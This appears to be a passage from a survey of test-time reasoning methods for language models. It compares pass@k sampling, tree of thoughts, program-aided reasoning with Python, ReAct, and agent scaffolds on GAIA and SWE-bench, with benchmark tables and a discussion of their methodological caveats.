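A high pass@k means that k samples usually include at least one correct answer, which is useful only to someone who can identify it. Chen and colleagues took 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass.

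| How one program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only one sample | 37.7% |
| The sample with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
| Any sample that passes the tests | 77.5% |

A programmer who already has the tests can get the 77.5%, while someone who sees a single autocomplete suggestion gets a result closer to the first two figures.

As the number of attempts grows, the gap widens between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often a selection method picks one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or from a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, rose only from 40.5%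 to 41.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, the task is to repair faults in real software, and unit tests can check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, and anyone who has the tests could use the whole gain because the tests can pick out the correct repairs.

With thousands of attempts, pass@k also starts to reward guessing. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt but produced at least one correct answer for 57% of them with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, which are much easier to get right by luck than proofs or programs, so a fair share of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

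Even tests and other automatic checks let some wrong answers through. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the check accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If the user keeps sampling until the check accepts something,

P(accepted answer is correct) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 10% and f = 5%, this is 69%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more sampling makes up for a check that rejects good answers, but can't separate the bad answers that pass from the good ones.

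### Tree of thoughts

Voting and pass@k only look at finished attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model judge partial solutions so that a program could drop the bad ones early. The tester first decides what counts as one "thought", such as an equation or a crossword word. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Propose: the model suggests several next thoughts for each partial solution that is still in play.
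2. Evaluate: the model rates each extended partial solution, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. Keep or backtrack: a breadth-first search keeps the b best partial solutions and extends them all. A depth-first search follows the most promising one until the model finishes or rates it too low, then returns to the last point with an untried alternative.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) maps the steps of Tree of Thoughts onto classical search algorithms. The language model supplies the moves and the estimate of how good a position is, which programmers used to write by hand or train separately.

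The main test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each exactly once, to get 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, part of the tree could look like this:

| Step | Proposed equation | Numbers left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Keep |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Drop, 24 is out of reach |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Keep |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Drop, 24 is out of reach |
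| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. A single chain of thought that begins with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24, and about 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first equation.

### The GPT-4 results of 2023

Yao and colleagues used 100 relatively hard puzzles:

| Method with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
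| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 9.0% |
| Any of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 1 partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 5 | 74% |

The often-quoted jump from 4% to 74% compares one attempt with a long search. The 49% from 100 chains of thought is a better baseline, because a user could check each proposed expression with a calculator and pick out a correct one. The model wrote about 5,500 tokens per puzzle for the tree search and 6,700 for the 100 chains, although the search cost more in total ($0.74 against $0.47). More attempts and a calculator can therefore account for a large part of the improvement, and the search added roughly the last 25 points.

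In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 109.1 model calls per puzzle for tree of thoughts, against one for chain-of-thought. They then put examples of a complete search, including dead ends, into the prompt, and GPT-4 imitated the search in a single call. It solved 71% of the puzzles this way, compared with 69% for tree of thoughts in their table. At least for this game, GPT-4 could explore and backtrack in its own text, which an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt had given it no example of doing.

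On 20 small crosswords, the depth-first search got 60% of the words right, compared with 20% when it could not backtrack and 15.6% for chain-of-thought. GPT-4, which rated the partial grids, sometimes rejected a correct one because it mistook a rare word for a typing error. A search that ignored these rejections solved three puzzles that the normal search missed.

In the Game of 24, good proposals mattered more than good ratings. GPT-4 proposals with GPT-3.5 ratings solved 64% of the puzzles, while the reverse combination solved 31%. Tree search helped little on tasks that don't need a search. On 100 questions each, a simple version beat chain-of-thought by 4 points on GSM8K and by 1 on StrategyQA.

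### Ten strategies on one small model

Most papers on these methods report a single score per task. *ReasonBENCH* ran ten strategies on one small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, and repeated each run 30 times. The six tasks were the Game of 24, HumanEval, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), SciBench (college science problems), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and writing Shakespearean sonnets that contain three given words. In the table, scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and costs are multiples of the cost of direct prompting.

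| Strategy | What it does | Mean score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Answers at once | 0.13 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | Writes steps first | 0.28 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | Votes over several chains | 0.23 | 13 |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and actions | 0.30 | 12 |
| Reflexion | Retries after criticising its last attempt | 0.31 | 14 |
| Tree of thoughts, depth-first | Follows one branch, then backtracks | 0.09 | 19 |
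| Tree of thoughts, breadth-first | Keeps several branches | 0.41 | 81 |
| Graph of Thoughts | Also merges and refines branches | 0.34 | 92 |
| RAP | Simulates future steps to plan ahead | 0.37 | 99 |
| Fleet of Agents | Runs many searches and copies the promising ones | 0.45 | 60 |

Higher spending usually improved scores, but not always. Depth-first search cost 19 times as much as direct prompting and scored lower, and Fleet of Agents scored higher than three search methods that cost more.

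Formatting explains a good part of the differences between strategies. Depth-first search scored at or near zero on HumanEval, HotpotQA and SciBench, where other strategies did better with the same model, and *ReasonBENCH* attributes this to a mismatch in answer format. In a before-and-after comparison, with clearer prompts and an improved parser, the score for direct prompting rose from 0.11 to 0.31, chain-of-thought from 0.28 to 0.40, self-consistency from 0.23 to 0.41 and Fleet of Agents from 0.46 to 0.55. Self-consistency moved from clearly behind chain-of-thought to slightly ahead of it, and the gap between direct prompting and the best strategy shrank by about a third.

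The protocol also favoured the elaborate strategies in two ways. Most tasks limited each response to 200 or 300 tokens, which restricts a long chain of thought more than a method that makes many calls. On HotpotQA, the elaborate strategies could also look up documents, which may explain part of their advantage there.

GPT-4.1 Nano is a weak model with no trained chain of thought, so these results are a poor guide to how much search would add to a current reasoning model. *ReasonBENCH* also tested 12 newer models with direct prompting alone. Their mean scores ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash, well above the best strategy on GPT-4.1 Nano.

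### Variation between identical reruns

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop scores from varying between identical runs. *ReasonBENCH* compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three tasks. In two of the nine combinations, the score never varied. In the other seven, the spread at temperature zero was about as wide as at 0.7, and sometimes wider.

This seems to contradict greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. One likely explanation is that providers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then diverge. *ReasonBENCH* lists batching among the possible causes, along with random choices within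 the strategies themselves, but did not test which is responsible.

Variation between reruns can put two methods in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, ReAct had the highest average and Fleet of Agents came next, but ReAct scored higher in only 77% of the paired runs. A researcher who ran each method once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of finding a tie or the opposite result. If the differences between runs are roughly normally distributed, ReAct would come out ahead about 90% of the time when averaging three runs of each method, and about 99% of the time when averaging ten. These estimates apply only to these 100 questions, because rerunning them does not show how the methods would do on others.

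Variation between reruns can matter this much despite being a tiny share of the total variance, because the much larger share from differences in question difficulty mostly cancels when two methods are tested on the same questions.

Better prompts and parsers raised the scores without making them more stable. Using a larger model from the same family improved both the scores and their stability. On the Game of 24, so did replacing the model's ratings of partial solutions with a program that checked whether 24 was still reachable. A wrong rating early on can make the search discard the only good branch, so noisy ratings make the whole search unpredictable.

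### Search around current reasoning models

The Game of 24 no longer needs an external search. On Yao and colleagues' 100 puzzles, the best of the newer models in *ReasonBENCH* scored 95.9% with direct prompting, while no strategy got GPT-4.1 Nano above 21.3%. The puzzles have been public for years, so some of the newer models may have seen solutions. The result also fits what Sel and colleagues found with GPT-4, because a reasoning model can try a combination, reject it and try another within one response. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes how developers can teach a model to explore this way by training it on successful paths from a tree search.

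The closest evidence on tree search with a reasoning model comes from extra sampling, since neither Yao and colleagues nor *ReasonBENCH* tested that combination. Ma and Zhang took the answer chosen by a vote over 16 samples, then collected eight more responses and replaced that answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the new responses were more reasoning from the same model, the answer hardly ever changed, and it never changed when seven of the eight had to agree. When the model wrote programs that were then run, and six of the eight had to agree, the method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and turned no correct answers into wrong ones.

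Using a stronger model for the eight extra responses improved the answers of the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, at some thresholds. But the combination always scored lower than a simple vote over the stronger model's eight responses, so the 16 samples from the weaker model used extra compute and made the result worse.

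## Program-aided reasoning

The extra responses that Ma and Zhang collected were most useful when the model wrote programs and a computer ran them. In program-aided reasoning, the model also writes a program, usually in Python. An interpreter (software that carries out a program's instructions) runs it, and the tester grades the output. In the basic form, the model responds once and, unlike in ReAct, doesn't receive the output.

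Two teams published the method almost simultaneously. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) rewrote the steps of solved examples from earlier chain-of-thought prompts as Python, with variables named after the things in each problem. They left the final answers out of the examples, so the model learned to leave the calculation to the interpreter. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar method, but its programs can also call SymPy, a library that solves equations. The method also works without solved examples, although the model then tended to write its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter ignores. Chen and colleagues discouraged this by lowering the probability of the # sign, which begins a comment in Python.

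### One problem in words and in code

In one GSM8K problem, a bumper car rink has 12 red cars, 2 fewer green cars than red ones, 3 times as many blue cars as green ones, and some yellow cars. The rink has 75 cars in total, so 23 are yellow. Gao and colleagues created a variant called GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. In the GSM-Hard version of this problem, the rink has 9,318,738 red cars. The table compares the chain of thought from OpenAI's Codex with an equivalent program.

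| Cars | Steps in words (Codex) | Steps in code | Possible mistake in either form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9318738 | `red = 9318738` | Copying the number wrongly |
| Green | 9318738 − 2 = 9318736 | `green = red - 2` | Misreading "fewer" |
| Blue | 3 × 9318736 = 27956208 | `blue = 3 * green` | Tripling the wrong colour |
| Yellow | 75 − 9318738 − 9318736 − 27956208 = −55828829 | `yellow = 75 - red - green - blue` | Leaving out a colour |

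Codex set up every line correctly but got the final subtraction wrong. The program does the same subtraction correctly and gives −46,593,607. Code removes the risk of miscalculation in the last three lines, but a syntax error or a missing library can leave the tester with no answer.

### Formalisation and execution

The example suggests splitting success into two parts. Let F mean that the model formalises the problem correctly, by choosing the right quantities and operations, and let E mean that the calculation is then carried out without error. Leaving aside lucky answers,

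P(correct) = P(F) × P(E | F)

With an interpreter, the second factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly P(F), the rate at which the model translates problems into correct code. A program that won't run counts as a failed translation.

Gao and colleagues found that Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems when Python ran its programs, but 23.2% when Codex had to work out the programs' results itself. If Python made no errors and the programs were equally good in both conditions, Codex got the right result for only about 32% of its correct programs (23.2 / 72.0).

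Models do much better when they can work through the program step by step, as detailed scores from the planning experiment by Sprague and colleagues show:

| Protocol | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM-Hard | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no program | 96.1% | 47.8% | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Program, model answers at once | 42.2% | 15.8% | 39.3% | 17.4% |
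| Program, model works through it | 94.7% | 49.7% | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Program, Python runs it | 94.4% | 68.0% | 90.5% | 70.4% |

On ordinary GSM8K problems, both models scored about the same whether they executed their programs themselves or Python did, and slightly higher with plain chain-of-thought. On GSM-Hard, dividing the third row by the fourth gives an execution rate of about 73% for both models. These rates are rough because the interpreter condition used a different prompt from the others.

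The remaining errors also fit the split. Chen and colleagues sorted 198 failures of their method on questions about financial tables and text into categories, none of which was calculation error. The program used wrong values in 47% of the failures, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. The other 5% were correct answers that the grader had rejected.

A solver can't help when the model translates the problem badly. Sprague and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate FOLIO, a set of logic problems, into formal statements for an automatic theorem prover. About 25% of the translations would not run, and accuracy fell from 70.4% with chain-of-thought to 62.6%, even though the researchers replaced each failed run with a random guess. On another logic dataset, where only 8% failed to run, the prover raised accuracy from 59.2% to 90.7%. Early general-purpose models had the same difficulty with Python.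 Gao and colleagues found that writing programs lowered the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-001 from 26.5% to 8.6% but raised that of its successor, text-davinci-002, from 46.9% to 65.8%.

### The comparisons of 2022

The original results for Codex showed a modest gain on GSM8K and a very large one on GSM-Hard:

| Protocol | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
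| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Gao and colleagues also compared 25 chains of thought for original questions with those for the same questions with larger numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so most of the drop in accuracy from 65.6% to 23.1% probably came from arithmetic errors.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gain on GSM8K, from 63.1% to 71.6%. Using a calculator to correct the equations in the chain of thought raised the score only to 65.4%, because this correction was rigid and missed many errors. The gain was larger on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data with numbers often in the millions, where Codex's score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4's score rose from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

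Most of GSM-Hard's reference answers come from model-written programs, which limits how much its scores can show. Gao and colleagues needed new answers for 1,319 altered questions, each with a large number inserted. For the 71% that their method had solved in the original version, they put the large number into the model's program and reran it. For most of the others, they sampled more programs until one gave the original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. A check of 25 programs found no errors, but if a question is ambiguous, its reference answer follows the code-writing model's interpretation.

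The altered questions can also be absurd, such as one in which a rink has minus 46 million yellow cars. *MARIO* (2024), which combines written analysis with code, criticizes GSM-Hard for including negative ages and fractional numbers of people. A model loses the point if it detects the problem and rounds the result or declines to give it, but not if it prints whatever the program returns.

These flaws may explain why, in results from Sprague and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM-Hard even when Python did the arithmetic. Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so miscalculation can't account for the 26-point drop. GSM-Hard results are good evidence that these models miscalculate with large numbers, but they probably understate how well the models translate problems into code.

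### The same model with and without Python

Many current models can run code while reasoning and decide when to do so. According to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), developers have recently begun to train this skill with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a code interpreter. It used only problems for which a language model judged Python helpful but not sufficient.

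| Model | Without Python | With Python | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |

With 1,000 problems, the standard error of each difference is at most about 2 points, so the last four changes could be due to chance. Python made no clear difference for those models, perhaps because some of them rarely used it. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, while models without trained reasoning did so much less often. A small gain from access to Python therefore doesn't show that running code is useless.

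The gap has also closed on ordinary GSM8K problems, where the stronger models that Sprague and colleagues tested did no better with Python. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with short numerical answers, any method has little room left to improve scores. *AgentMath* (2025) quotes scores of 98.7% on the 2024 exam and 99.5% on the 2025 exam for o4-mini with tools. The same model's 19-point gain on the problems chosen by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues shows how much the gap depends on the test.

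For long enough calculations, the gap can't close completely. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that a loop over ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens to write in Python, while going through the cases in words takes tokens for each one. So for any token limit, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written calculation doesn't. A model without Python could still solve the problem if it found a shortcut, so the argument applies only to carrying out a given procedure.

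Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python, and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python model and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the Python model led by about 9 points. But it had received extra reinforcement learning that the text-only model had not, so part of its advantage may come from that training.

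Taking Python away from a model that was trained with it can mislead in the opposite direction. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a large drop in such a model's score when it could no longer run its code, because it kept relying on output it never received. The score then understates what the same base model could do if trained to reason in text alone. This drop is avoidable, since the models in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) learned to use Python and kept or improved their text-only scores on most benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) also tests the untrained base models, prompted to use the interpreter, to separate the effect of training from that of access to Python. Lin and Xu's comparison lacks this control.

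### Tool-induced myopia

A model that uses a program may reach a correct answer with little mathematical reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that a model with access to a tool narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In their example, a model asked to find a minimum derives it step by step when it has no access to Python. When it can use Python, it finds the right value by numerical search but never proves that no smaller value exists. Both responses would get full marks on a test that grades only final answers.

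To measure the effect, they looked only at responses with correct final answers. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Measure | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the reference solution that are missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons won, with GPT-5 as judge | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Correctness of steps, according to a reward model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

All three averages suggest that reasoning was somewhat shallower with Python. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, as expected when an interpreter does the calculating, but unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions became more common.

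The evidence is weaker for the models that gained most from Python. GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python in 58.6% of comparisons, and o4-mini's in 50.9%. Both models did worse with Python on the other two measures, but those measures also have problems. Counting missing steps penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. The reward model scored GPT-4.1 mini much higher than GPT-5, which suggests it handles long solutions badly. Models with Python also solved more problems, so their correct solutions may cover harder problems.

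Reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose, though difficult problems may need more calls. A manual review of 70 solutions found myopia in 54.3% of them. These solutions were chosen because the automatic measures had flagged them, so the rate among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the earlier ones with Python in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. These small changes suggest that a tester who wants good explanations may have to accept slightly fewer correct answers.

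### Is using code a fair way to pass the test?

Suppose a test asks how many positive whole numbers below 10,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 7. A person might subtract the 3,333 multiples of 3 and the 1,428 multiples of 7 from 9,999, then add back the 476 multiples of 21 that were subtracted twice. A Python loop can check every number and count those that qualify. Both methods give 5,714, but only the first requires knowing to correct for double counting.

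On one view, the loop is a good solution. People use calculators and spreadsheets too, and recognising that a short program can solve a problem is itself a useful skill. Sprague and colleagues lean towards this view, describing chain-of-thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to symbolic solvers and recommending a solver whenever the task allows it. This view suits claims about what a product can do for its users. A company that wants correct totals from financial reports should test the model with Python, since it should also deploy the model that way.

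The opposing view is that the interpreter replaces the ability under test. When a benchmark is meant to measure calculation, a score obtained with Python is almost no evidence of how well the model itself calculates. Trying every case can also solve a problem without the mathematical insight it was meant to test. This view is appropriate for claims about reasoning without tools, whether a model can justify its answers, and how it will do on problems too large or abstract to check by computer. The same disagreement arises when a model answers a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program.

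## ReAct-style tool use and agent scaffolds

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", passes every tool result back to the model, which can use it to choose the next step. In basic program-aided reasoning, the model does not receive its program's output. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on factual questions, fact-checking, household tasks and online shopping.

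### The loop

The tester supplies a task, some tools and a limit on the number of steps. A program then runs this loop:

1. Send the model the full record so far: the task and all earlier thoughts, actions and results.
2. Have the model write a thought and then an action, such as a search.
3. If the action is "finish", return the answer it contains and stop.
4. Otherwise, carry out the action and add the thought, the action and the result to the record.
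5. Go back to step 1, unless the loop has reached its limit.

A thought can set a plan or draw a conclusion, but only a tool can bring new information into the record.

One HotpotQA question asks for the elevation of the region reached by the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The model has a search tool that returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article and a look-up tool that finds the next sentence containing a given phrase.

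| Step | Thought, in short | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the region, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | A general description |
| 2 | The eastern sector is not mentioned | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation is still missing | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two regions |
| 4 | The American one is meant | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
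| 5 | That answers the question | Finish | 1,800 to 7,000 feet |

Yao and colleagues wrote this trace by hand as one of six examples for the model to imitate. The search in step 3 returns an ambiguous name, and step 4 corrects for it. A model that had to write all its searches in advance could not have made this correction.

The model rereads the whole record at every step, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If the record starts with s tokens and each step adds d, then over n steps the model reads

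input tokens = n × s + d × n(n − 1) / 2

With s = 1,000 and d = 500, 10 steps take 32,500 input tokens and 40 steps take 430,000. Quadrupling the steps therefore multiplies the input tokens by about 13, although providers usually charge less for recently cached text.

### The results of 2022

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with simpler protocols on HotpotQA and on Fever, a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or undecidable.

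| Protocol with PaLM 540B | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it fails to finish | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if the samples disagree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points on Fever but trailed it by 2 points on HotpotQA, where it also did slightly worse than direct answering. In a manual review of 200 HotpotQA responses, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action, and in another 23% the search returned nothing useful. Methods that combined the two did best because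 access to Wikipedia had replaced one kind of error with others.

ReAct helped more in tasks that a model can't complete without acting. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it succeeded in 57% of games on average across six prompts and in 71% with the best prompt, while the best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for human experts.

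*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the solved examples and the test tasks, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. In its experiments, even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected performance. This objection applies mainly to models that learn the loop from examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already found that training smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful traces moved ReAct from the worst of four methods to the best. Developers now commonly train their models to call tools.

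### Three scaffolds on GAIA

ReAct is now a standard baseline for more elaborate scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) compared it with two of them on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, a planner splits up the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater accepts the work or asks for changes. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

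Starace tested five models on 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts per question under each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, flawed runs excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, flawed runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
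| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is at Level 2, where Opus 4.7 scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. The gap is this large only after Starace excludes the flawed runs, in which Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read. These errors mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, and Opus finished only about 80% of its Level 2 runs with them. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had failed all the flawed runs, and 28 if it had done as well on them as on the rest. The true figure is probably in between, because the error occurred when the model fetched web pages and may therefore have affected harder questions more often. At Level 1, excluding the flawed runs reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

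The ReAct baseline also had different tools. Its model operated a web browser page by page, while both planning scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor. Comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with that of the tools. Opus gained about equally from both planning scaffolds, so its 28-point gain could come largely from better access to the web. For other models, the design of the loop seems to matter by itself. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

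Starace turned off reasoning for all five models to limit costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing chain of thought. If so, its advantage would shrink with reasoning turned on. The smallest gaps are also hard to distinguish from noise. If each score had an independent error of 3 points, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of 5 points, close to the gap for GPT-5.5.

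Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held within the Claude family on Level 1 but not on Level 2. A prediction that planning ahead would help with attached files also failed, though only 16 questions had suitable documents.

On Level 2, ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. Part of this difference must come from the browser, which needs several calls to find what a search returns in one. ReAct also recovered less often from failed tool calls. When an attempt included one, ReAct gave a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor.

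### Coding agents in different scaffolds

Most coding studies of 2026 found smaller differences in success and larger ones in cost. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at Shandong University ran seven models in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the record. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, send longer instructions, and compress the record when it grows too long.

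Unlike most earlier comparisons, the study also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. The table gives the share of tasks solved for the four models that ran on 445 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two identical runs.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
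| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

For eight of the twelve pairs of scaffolds, the 90% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points. On a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run, while changing the model changed 26%.

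A single run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. In DeepSeek's first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have looked statistically significant on its own.

The clearest real effect is OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests the same cause, but the increase was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so the Qwen result would be a poor guide to choosing a scaffold for DeepSeek.

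Cost depended just as much on the pairing of model and scaffold. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success, while Opus 5.5 cost nearly the same in all three scaffolds. Claude Code starts every record with 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent starts with 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the longer history added more to the cost than the shorter instructions saved. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, reports a similar case. Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, but cost 2.8 times as much in mini-SWE-agent.

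Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger difference in token use. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per step, which is very low for a program that resends a growing record. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it compares totals, but they also list differences in token accounting among its possible causes.

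One such mistake led Arjmandi (2026) to withdraw the cost figures in an earlier version of *Harness or Model?*, because the software had counted cached tokens twice for one scaffold. The study compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks with Anthropic's scaffold than with deepagents, and GPT-5.5 solved 1.25 points more with OpenAI's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

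For Opus 4.8, the small average combines two opposite differences. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

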